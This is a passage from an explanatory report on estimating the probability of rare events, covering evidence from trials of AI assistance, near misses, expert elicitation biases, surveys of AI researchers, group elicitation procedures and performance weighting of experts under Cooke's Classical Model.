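The developers knew roughly how long each task had taken, but not how long it would have taken under the other condition. Experience without that comparison did little to correct their expectations. The evidence comes from only 16 people, and the trial did not test whether seeing the measured times for both conditions would have corrected their beliefs.

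The slowdown estimate from METR's first trial is now out of date. Its second trial began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

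METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Lower pay may have discouraged others, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording their time. As developers relied more on AI, they stopped doing the unaided work that could have tested their beliefs.

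It is unclear whether developers still overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial or because they do different work. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could check published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value.

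### Substitutes for missing outcomes

#### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused an accident but didn't, because a safeguard worked or people were lucky. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can show that a risk estimate is wrong before anyone is hurt.

Suppose engineers expect a seal to erode on 1 flight in 100 and an eroded seal to fail 1 time in 10, so they put the risk of failure at 1 in 1,000 per flight. On the first 24 flights, the seal erodes six times but never fails. That is a quarter of flights, so if an eroded seal still fails 1 time in 10, the risk is 1 in 40. The six eroded seals that held are weak evidence of safety, because six successes with no failures are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

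People often see only the reassuring side of near-misses. In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants rated a manager who had taken shortcuts on a spacecraft project. They rated the manager about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when it had gone smoothly, and lower when the shortcuts had led to failure. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a forecast dust storm. They were more willing to drive if they knew that the rover had survived earlier storms, even though this was weak evidence that it would survive the next one.

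In research published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss made clear how close it had come to causing harm. An organisation's report should therefore record not just that no damage occurred, but also which safeguards failed, which one prevented the accident and how much margin remained, so that people can update their estimate of the risk.

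#### Failures of components

Engineers can also get feedback on the parts of a system, as the analysts on the Reactor Safety Study did with pumps and valves. This feedback can correct the estimated failure rate of each part without showing whether the parts fail independently.

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flood or a maintenance error, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 900. Each pump's failure rate is the same in both cases, so engineers need records of pumps failing together, or tests that expose both pumps to the same stress, to choose between the two figures.

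#### Simulated cases

Simulations can give experts practice with events they rarely meet at work. They worked for the medical students who saw correct probabilities of death from heart disease, because researchers already knew how the risk factors related to death.

When nobody knows the true relationship, a simulation teaches experts the designers' assumptions. Reactor operators can practise responding to a broken pipe, but if the designers have underestimated how often pipes break, practice will not correct the estimate and may make operators more confident in it. Simulations are therefore better for teaching people to recognise and respond to a problem than for teaching them to estimate how often it will occur.

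#### Training and scoring forecasters

Another approach is to train people on questions that will soon have answers. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Don Moore, recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, updated them as news arrived and received Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

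Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that a training course lasting less than an hour improved volunteers' forecasts. The course taught them, among other things, to look for comparable past events, average several estimates and review their mistakes. Over four years of tournaments, the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of a control group. A 10% improvement, for example, would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18. Practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

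The effect is modest but easy to obtain, and random assignment makes it stronger evidence than a comparison between experienced and inexperienced forecasters. Forecasters in the tournament received regular scores on many questions, which experts on rare events usually lack. Experts on reactors or volcanoes could get similar scores by forecasting more frequent events in their field, such as equipment faults or small earthquakes. Analysts who want to weight experts can also score them on seed questions, whose answers are known or soon will be.

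#### Controlled trials

A controlled trial can measure part of a risk directly by creating a comparison that ordinary experience lacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one such trial, which concerned the fear that AI models could help untrained people make biological weapons. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over several weeks, the novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus.

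Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The trial therefore found no evidence that AI increased the completion rate. Although it was designed to replace missing outcomes, too few people succeeded for it to rule out a large effect. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval for the rate with AI of about one-fifth to nearly three times the internet-only rate.

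The individual tasks provided more data, and people with AI did better on four of the five. For example, 69% of people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the data, the researchers decided to pool the tasks, and they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

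These figures are a better basis for estimating how models affect novices' laboratory work than an expert's impression of how helpful a model's answers look. To estimate the risk of an attack, an analyst would still have to judge how many people would try, what skills they would start with and whether they could obtain the materials. The figures also apply only to the models the participants used, so more capable models would need a new trial.

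## How to ask experts for the probability of a rare event

The available records, near misses and trials usually do not supply every number a risk estimate needs, so the analyst has to ask experts for the rest. Elicitation is a planned procedure for asking them. It needs planning because the list of causes experts see, the order of the questions and the units of the answer can all change the estimate. For very small probabilities, the change can be far larger than the usual disagreement between experts.

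### Causes that the question leaves out

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a list of causes is incomplete. They showed one group a fault tree for a car that fails to start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". This group attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems", and 39% to the starting system, ignition and vandalism together. A second group saw the tree without those three branches. They attributed 14% of failures to "all other problems", but would have attributed about 47% if they had fully allowed for the missing causes.

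Car mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have. Asking people to think about what the tree might have left out only partly corrected the error.

Some of the effect may come from how people sorted the causes. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that someone who sees no ignition branch may count an ignition fault as a battery problem. That person remembers the fault, but the remaining branches still look more important than they are.

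In *Fault Trees*, people judged a cause more important when they saw it split into two branches. An analyst who splits human error into six kinds but leaves equipment failure whole may therefore raise the experts' estimate for human error without giving them any new evidence.

The usual remedy is to have experts list causes before they see anyone else's list, then compare their lists with records of accidents and near misses. To account for causes nobody has thought of, analysts can look at how often past accidents in the field had a cause that earlier analyses missed. Benjamin and colleagues, who published the recalculated shuttle risks, propose adding a margin to the calculated risk to cover such causes.

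### Ranges that are too narrow

Experts in many fields give ranges that are too narrow, as the information technology specialists did. In the 1970s, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. The embankment was then raised until it failed, at a height outside all seven ranges. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. They probably relied on similar theories, so their errors were unlikely to be independent, but a client who consulted all seven would still have been misled.

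*Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be, and that their width depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a format with four questions:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
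2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest figures?

Experts can be asked to choose a range and then say how confident they are that it contains the answer. The more common format asks for a range at a fixed level of confidence, such as 80%, which people find hard to produce. In three studies where epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists chose the range first, ranges that should have contained the answer 80% of the time did so 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in most earlier research.

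Because each expert chooses a different level of confidence, the analyst must rescale the ranges before comparing them. The usual method stretches each side of the range in proportion. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest and C the stated confidence in percent, the 90% range runs from

B − (B − L) × 90/C to B + (U − B) × 90/C

This formula can fail for small numbers. Suppose an engineer expects 4 of 1,000 valves to stick, gives a range of 1 to 10 and is 60% confident in it. The formula gives a 90% range of −0.5 to 13 valves, but the number can't be negative. Stretching the range by ratios keeps the lower limit above zero. The best guess is 4 times the lowest value, and raising that ratio to the power 90/60 gives 8, so the new lower limit is 4/8, or 0.5. The same calculation puts the upper limit at about 16.

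### Numbers that pull the answer towards them

People who have just seen a number tend to give an estimate close to it, even when the number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

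Knowing the subject does not prevent anchoring. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents inspect a house and value it, and varied only the asking price in the information pack. Agents who saw a higher asking price gave higher valuations, though few agents said the asking price was an important consideration.

Experts may anchor on last year's estimate, a regulator's target or the first figure someone mentions in a meeting. Analysts can withhold such figures until every expert has written down an estimate. The order of questions may matter too. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, describe a procedure in which experts give lower and upper limits before a best estimate, because an expert who starts with a best estimate may then set both limits close to it.

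Anchors are hard to avoid entirely when experts estimate the probability of a rare event. Few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, so analysts offer familiar risks for comparison, and those risks can act as anchors.

### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of this kind comes from research connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants in the tournament estimated the chances of human extinction and other catastrophes. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

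In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X". They first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for AI, lower than in the original survey by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

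The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which one affected the answers. People who answer in percentages may use whole numbers out of habit, which makes 1% feel like the smallest possible answer. Or the examples may have drawn people towards one in several million. To separate these explanations, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or odds) and examples (shown or not). The experiment also tested only members of the public. Specialists who had already settled on a figure would probably change their answers less.

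Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked people how deadly they thought various illnesses and accidents were, using risks with known death rates. Some people estimated deaths per 100,000 people affected, while others estimated deaths in a year or survivors for each death. After conversion to the same units, the average estimate for influenza ranged from 6 to more than 500 deaths per 100,000 cases, depending on the question.

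Even experienced forecasters sometimes give answers that they probably don't mean literally. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 tournament participants put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did so for nuclear war. Someone who really meant zero would have to keep that estimate whatever evidence arrived. Some of these participants may have rounded down.

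#### Remedies for very small probabilities

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023), writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people usually ignore very small probabilities but exaggerate them once asked about them. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters contradict themselves when judging such probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the true values. It was also testing comparisons, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, the risk of being struck by lightning. Replying to the post, Stan Pinsent suggested first asking which powers of ten the probability falls between (1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say), then asking for a more exact figure.

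The scale on the form also affects how easily experts can distinguish very small probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale for medical experts that has both numbers and words, with "(almost)" added to the words at each end to mark very small and very large probabilities. Having both makes the scale quicker to use, but on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 100%, everything below 1% falls in the first hundredth of the line. If each step is ten times the last, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 have separate positions.

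Odds can also confuse people who read the results. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. It recommends giving a statistic in more than one format. An analyst could likewise show each expert their answer as a percentage, as odds and as a number of events per million, and ask whether all three look right. If an expert said 2% but thinks 20,000 in a million looks wrong, the analyst can't use the estimate yet.

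### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times about the future of their field. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents and used almost the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 rounds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions a fourth round in 2024 but was written before the results were available, so the 2023 figures are the most recent used here.

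The survey asked some respondents when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. Machines that could do every task could do every occupation, so the dates should be close. According to the news site DailyAI, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. One possible reason for the 69-year gap is that respondents asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated.

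Answers to the questions about extinction differed much less than the two dates did. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad. AI Impacts called these answers consistent. However, the median was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI in general, and 10% when the question specified that humans' inability to control AI would be the cause. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome appear more likely. All the questions also asked for percentages, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shift like the one the public showed when answering in odds.

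Surveys can ask about timing with fixed-date questions (how likely is the event by 2050?) or fixed-probability questions (in which year will its probability reach 50%?). In AI Impacts' surveys, fixed-probability questions have tended to produce earlier dates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, gave each respondent one kind or the other. Splitting respondents this way lets readers see whether the format affected the answers, though not which format gives more accurate ones.

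A survey report can also misstate what the question asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 to a panel of experts, and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match for what had happened. It then presented the average answer for the fastest scenario, 23%, as that scenario's probability. The expected share of the panel choosing a scenario can be very different from the probability that it happens. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the fastest scenario and 77% a slower one, the average answer would be 23%, but none of them would expect the panel as a whole to judge that the fastest scenario had come true.

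### Four procedures for groups

Analysts usually consult several experts, so they must also decide how much the experts may learn from one another. The main procedures differ in how much they allow.

| Procedure | Anonymity | Discussion | Reasons | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Full | None directly | The facilitator may pass them on | Consensus, or an average of the last round |
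| IDEA | Final estimates only | Open, with a facilitator | Experts exchange them | A formula applied to the final estimates |
| Sheffield framework | None within the group | Open, with a facilitator | Experts exchange them and the facilitator records them | One distribution agreed by the group |
| Seismic-hazard practice | None | Formal workshops | Experts defend them in writing | A weighted set of models |

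#### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A facilitator then shows everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts answer again. After a few rounds, the facilitator reports the consensus or takes the average or median of the final answers. Anonymity keeps a senior or forceful expert from dominating and lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

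*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) compared the results of earlier experiments. Delphi groups beat a simple average of individual judgements in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

Experts' answers usually move closer together between rounds, but Hanea and colleagues point out that the answers do not always become more accurate. An expert who sees only that the median is 1% may move towards it just to avoid standing out. Feedback seems more useful when it includes the reasons for the answers. Even then, experts who can't talk to one another may not notice that they have understood the question differently.

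#### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the question and answers it privately. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers, and the experts discuss their evidence and what the question means. Each expert then makes a second, anonymous estimate, and the analyst combines these estimates with a formula. Experts use the four-question format to estimate an uncertain quantity. For the probability of an event, they give a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate.

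The limits are harder to interpret for an event that can happen only once. We can check an estimate that 1% to 5% of pumps will fail by counting the failures, but no observation will show whether a particular volcano had a 1% to 5% chance of erupting this year. Hanea and colleagues keep the limits mainly because setting them makes experts think harder about their best estimate. Some other procedures let experts choose from fixed bands instead, including Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which weights experts by their scores on questions with known answers. Equal bands are useless for rare events, because a set of ten would put 1 in 11 and 1 in a million in the same band.

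Discussion may lead experts to repeat one another's mistakes. The developers of IDEA could examine this because they competed in the same tournaments as the Good Judgment Project. Their 150 participants worked in groups of about ten, and each answered at least one of 155 questions. Answers within a group were about as strongly correlated after discussion as before. That is reassuring, but most questions concerned political, economic or military events whose outcomes would be known within a year. Engineers with the same training, discussing an accident that has never happened, may have fewer independent facts to offer one another.

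#### The Sheffield framework

Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield framework for small groups of experts, who usually meet in person. The facilitator gives the experts a dossier of the relevant evidence and trains them in judging probabilities. To estimate a pump's yearly failure rate, for example, each expert then privately writes down a plausible range, a median (a value the true rate is equally likely to be above or below) and the quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator plots everyone's answers, and the group discusses why they differ.

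The group then has to agree on one probability distribution. The experts can keep their own opinions, because the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after reading the evidence and hearing the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to their answer, shows them what it implies and lets them correct it. For example, the curve may give a 5% chance that the failure rate is above 1 in 50, and the group may think 5% is too high.

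This gives a decision-maker a single distribution with an explanation, and lets a group give more weight to the member who knows most about a point. But another group, or the same group with a different facilitator, might agree on something else. Hanea and colleagues warn that consensus by discussion is hard to reproduce and prone to overconfidence and groupthink. Having experts write their first estimates privately reduces that danger, but not the pressure to agree at the end. Few studies have compared the framework with alternatives on questions whose answers are known, so the evidence for it comes more from research into its separate steps.

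#### Seismic-hazard practice

Nuclear regulators need to know how often an earthquake will shake a reactor harder than it can withstand, which may be once in 10,000 years or less often. In the 1980s, two large studies gave very different answers for the same sites in the eastern United States. In one, a single expert's model of ground shaking strongly affected the average. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which American regulators and the power industry set up to resolve the differences, concluded in 1997 that many of them came from how the studies had used experts.

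The committee described four levels of study, from a small team reviewing the literature to a large panel. At the higher levels, resource experts present data, proponents argue for particular models, and evaluators must weigh all the models impartially, including their own. The experts typically meet at three workshops, on the data, the competing models and the preliminary results. A separate panel of reviewers follows the work and can object before it is finished.

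The evaluators record their conclusions in a logic tree, where each branch is an alternative assumption with a weight. One branch might give a fault a maximum magnitude of 6.5 with a weight of 0.7, and another a magnitude of 7 with a weight of 0.3. The tree is meant to cover the whole range of views that informed specialists could defend, so a minority model stays in it with a low weight. At the highest level, a facilitator combines the evaluators' trees, normally with equal weights.

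This procedure does more than the other three to make experts explain their reasoning, but it can take years. It also produces probabilities that no one can test against a few decades of records.

### Breaking the event into steps

Whichever procedure they use, analysts can ask about the event as a whole or about its parts. Suppose a dam will fail only if an extreme flood arrives, the spillway gate then fails to open and the crew can't open it by hand in time. Experts judge that such a flood arrives in 1 year in 50, that the gate fails 1 time in 20 and that the crew fails 1 time in 10. The yearly probability that the dam fails is

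1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Few experts could say directly whether a dam's risk of failure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The parts of that risk are easier to judge, as they were in the Reactor Safety Study. For the dam, experts can use river records, gate tests and drills. Because none of the separate probabilities is below 2%, this method also avoids some of the problems with response formats.

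Errors in the parts still accumulate. If each of the three figures may be too high or too low by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of about 7 (3 raised to the power √3). Breaking the event into steps therefore helps if a direct estimate would probably be further off than that, but it may not help if experts already know the overall rate well. MacGregor (2001), reviewing experiments on numerical estimates, likewise recommended the method when people are very uncertain about a quantity.

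#### Assumed independence

The multiplication is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps as given. Suppose the figure of 1 in 20 came from testing the gate on dry days. The flood may cut the power, so that the gate fails 1 time in 4, and it may block the road, so that the crew fails 1 time in 2. The probability is then

1/50 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/400

That is 25 times the first answer, though the test records were accurate. Analysts can reduce this error by asking how likely the gate is to fail during an extreme flood and what else such a flood would damage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence.

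Splitting an event into a long chain of steps can also make its estimated probability too low. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of following from the one before, but a cautious expert says 80% each time. Each answer would look reasonable on its own, but multiplying them gives about 11% for the whole chain, when the true probability is about 60%.

#### A missing branch

The dam might also fail if a landslide blocks the spillway. If this happens in 1 year in 2,000 and always destroys the dam, the total risk becomes about 1/10,000 + 1/2,000, or 6 in 10,000. The original tree included only a sixth of this risk, and more work on its three steps would not have revealed the omission. The engineers might not notice it, since the mechanics studied by Fischhoff and colleagues only partly noticed that branches were missing from a tree about cars.

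A University of Nottingham presentation explains that fault trees combine such causes using two basic kinds of gate. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one does. For rare events, analysts can roughly add the probabilities below an OR gate, and leaving out a cause always makes the total too low. Leaving out a safeguard below an AND gate makes the risk look too high, as would happen if nobody had mentioned a second gate on the dam.

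An organisation may also dislike the answer. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from further quantitative analysis until after the Challenger accident. In the meantime, the agency relied on qualitative methods, such as listing how each part could fail and what would follow.

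Trees can help even when nobody trusts the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 specialists in AI and catastrophic risk and three highly skilled general forecasters about the chance of AI-related extinction by 2100. It wanted to find earlier events whose outcomes would most change the interviewees' estimates, so that forecasters could ask about those events instead.

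### When to do research instead

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy*, supports elicitation but warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to research. He argues that it should build on the best available studies, and that organisations should use it only when they will still know too little by the time they have to decide. Developing and testing the questions well can take months. He adds that for some questions there may be no experts, meaning people whose knowledge gives them a basis for prediction. A panel of distinguished people will still produce numbers for such questions, and readers may treat them as findings.

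People who practise elicitation accept much of this. Aspinall, a specialist in volcanic risk, states in his lecture *Expert Elicitation* (2013) that elicitation cannot replace the scientific method and that forced agreement is not a valid scientific goal. He recommends elicitation when no other solution is available. Hanea and colleagues argue for elicitation on the grounds that decisions often can't wait for data, and that officials will then rely on somebody's judgement anyway. A documented procedure at least lets other people see who said what and why, repeat the exercise, and test the experts on questions with known answers.

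This is a good defence against the charge that elicitation is unscientific, but it doesn't address Morgan's point about questions on which nobody has relevant knowledge. Documentation can't supply that knowledge, and an expert's most accurate response to such a question may be a very wide range or a refusal to answer.

Elicitation can also guide research when the experts estimate each step separately, because their disagreements can show which step to study. If the dam's engineers agree about the flood but their estimates of the chance that the gate fails range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4, the owner will learn more by testing the gate with the power off than by asking another ten engineers.

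## Weighting experts by their measured accuracy

If the dam's engineers still disagree about the gate after the tests, the owner needs a way to combine their answers into one estimate. The simplest way is to weight every engineer equally. Another is to test the engineers on questions whose answers the analyst can check, and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method of this kind is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes 45 panels that used it, on subjects including gas pipelines, space debris and volcanoes.

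### From answers to weights

Experts on such a panel answer two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the client needs answered. The seed questions come from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst does or soon will.

For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the 5th percentile and a 5% chance of being above the 95th. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the chances of the true value falling in these intervals, from lowest to highest, are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 seed questions, the intervals would therefore ideally contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values.

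#### Statistical accuracy

The Classical Model's measure of calibration is called statistical accuracy. The analyst works out the share of true answers that fell into each interval and compares it with the expected share:

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the observed share in interval i and pᵢ is the expected share. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. D is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

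The statistical accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would get a D at least this large by chance. This is a p-value, which Cooke approximates using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means the expert's percentiles are very unlikely to be right.

Experts can get a respectable score by giving very wide ranges, so the method needs a second measure. For example, an expert scores 0.55 if the truth lies between their 5th and 95th percentiles on all ten seed questions, below their median on five and above it on five.

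#### Information

The information score is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. For each seed question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains the truth and every expert's percentiles, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The expert's information on that question is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the extended range that interval i covers. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The analyst averages I over the seed questions. If the answers to a question span several powers of ten, the analyst does the same calculation with the logarithms of the answers.

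#### The weight

An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy multiplied by information. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst divides the remaining products by their sum so that the weights add up to 1. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries different values, scores each combined distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff that gives the best score.

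The cutoff also encourages experts to answer honestly. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that with a cutoff, experts maximize their expected weight over a large number of seed questions by stating the percentiles they believe. Most panels answer about ten seed questions, and the proof does not guarantee the same result for so few.

### An example with three experts

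TU Delft's *3.7.3 The calibration score of the DM (2)*, a page from an online course, lists made-up answers from three experts to five seed questions. Each answer gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 24 | 11 | 68 | 47 | 31 |
| Expert A | 2, 5, 7 | 12, 13, 15 | 87, 89, 92 | 2, 5, 8 | 48, 50, 52 |
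| Expert B | 20, 23, 34 | 8, 10, 11 | 60, 70, 90 | 20, 35, 45 | 30, 35, 40 |
| Expert C | 20, 25, 28 | 10, 13, 15 | 65, 67, 70 | 42, 44, 46 | 32, 33, 35 |

Expert B's range misses the truth only on question 4, where the truth is above the 95th percentile. The other four answers fall two on each side of the median (an answer equal to a percentile counts as below it). The observed shares are therefore 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives

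D = 2 × 5 × (0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)) = 1.83

An expert with correct percentiles would get a D of 1.83 or more about 61% of the time, so B's statistical accuracy is 0.608. Expert C's ranges miss the true value twice, which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.327, and Expert A's miss it every time, which gives 0.00004.

On question 1, the true value and all the percentiles lie between 2 and 34, so the extended range runs from −1.2 to 37.2. C puts 90% of the probability on an interval 8 units wide, and B puts 90% on one 14 units wide. C's information is 1.15 and B's is 0.85.

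| Expert | Answers in the four intervals | Statistical accuracy | Average information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0, 2 | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.00005 | 0.00007 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 0.608 | 0.558 | 0.339 | 0.434 |
| C | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0.327 | 1.354 | 0.443 | 0.566 |

A has the highest information score but almost no weight. Accuracy usually affects the weights much more than information does, because accuracy can vary by several powers of ten within a panel while information varies much less. When two experts are about equally accurate, information can determine which one gets more weight. C gets more weight than B because C's ranges are much narrower, even though they miss the truth more often. The example uses no cutoff, but a cutoff of 0.05 would have changed only A's negligible weight.

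The combined distribution with these weights has a statistical accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.41 for one that weights the three experts equally. Its 90% ranges are also narrower on four of the five questions. On question 1, the range is 20 to 33 with performance weights and 3 to 32 with equal weights, because equal weighting gives A's answer as much influence as the others'.

This comparison overstates how well performance weighting works, because the same five questions both set the weights and test them. Five questions are also too few to give stable scores. Without question 5, B and C would both have an accuracy of 0.48. Without question 4, B's accuracy would be 0.84 and C's would be 0.48.

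### Testing the weights on other questions

Real experts differ almost as much as the invented ones. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 530 experts in 49 studies done after 2006. About three-quarters of them had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), the best expert on a panel typically scored hundreds of thousands of times higher than the worst on this measure. The ratios are this large mostly because the p-value falls quickly as misses accumulate, but they do show that some experts' ranges missed far more often than others'.

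Performance weighting nearly always wins when analysts score the combinations on the same seed questions that set the weights. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues count 76 wins in 78 studies. A fair test needs other questions, but the true answers to target questions seldom become known. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the result on the rest.

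Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. For each study, they set the weights with about 80% of the seeds and scored both combinations on the rest. They repeated this for every such split of the seeds. Ten seeds, for example, can be split into eight and two in 45 ways. They then averaged the results and compared the two combinations by the product of accuracy and information.

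Performance weighting had the higher average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this favourable would be 0.001. The product was typically 1.44 times as high as for equal weighting in cross-validation, compared with 3.36 times as high when the weights were set and tested on the same seeds. In individual studies, the ratio ranged from 7.5 for a panel on flight crew errors to less than 0.5 for a panel on surgery.

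Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, including the original 33, and performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42 of them. It did better because its ranges were more informative. Its average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. An expert with perfectly correct percentiles would average about 0.5, so Cooke and colleagues consider the loss modest. They add that doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% range.

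Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the decision. An owner choosing how high to build a dam may prefer a range that is too wide to one that excludes the flood that actually occurs. The test also has little power to detect ranges that are too narrow. If a panel has ten seed questions, each split leaves only two for testing, and a combination whose 90% range misses one of those two answers still scores 0.19.

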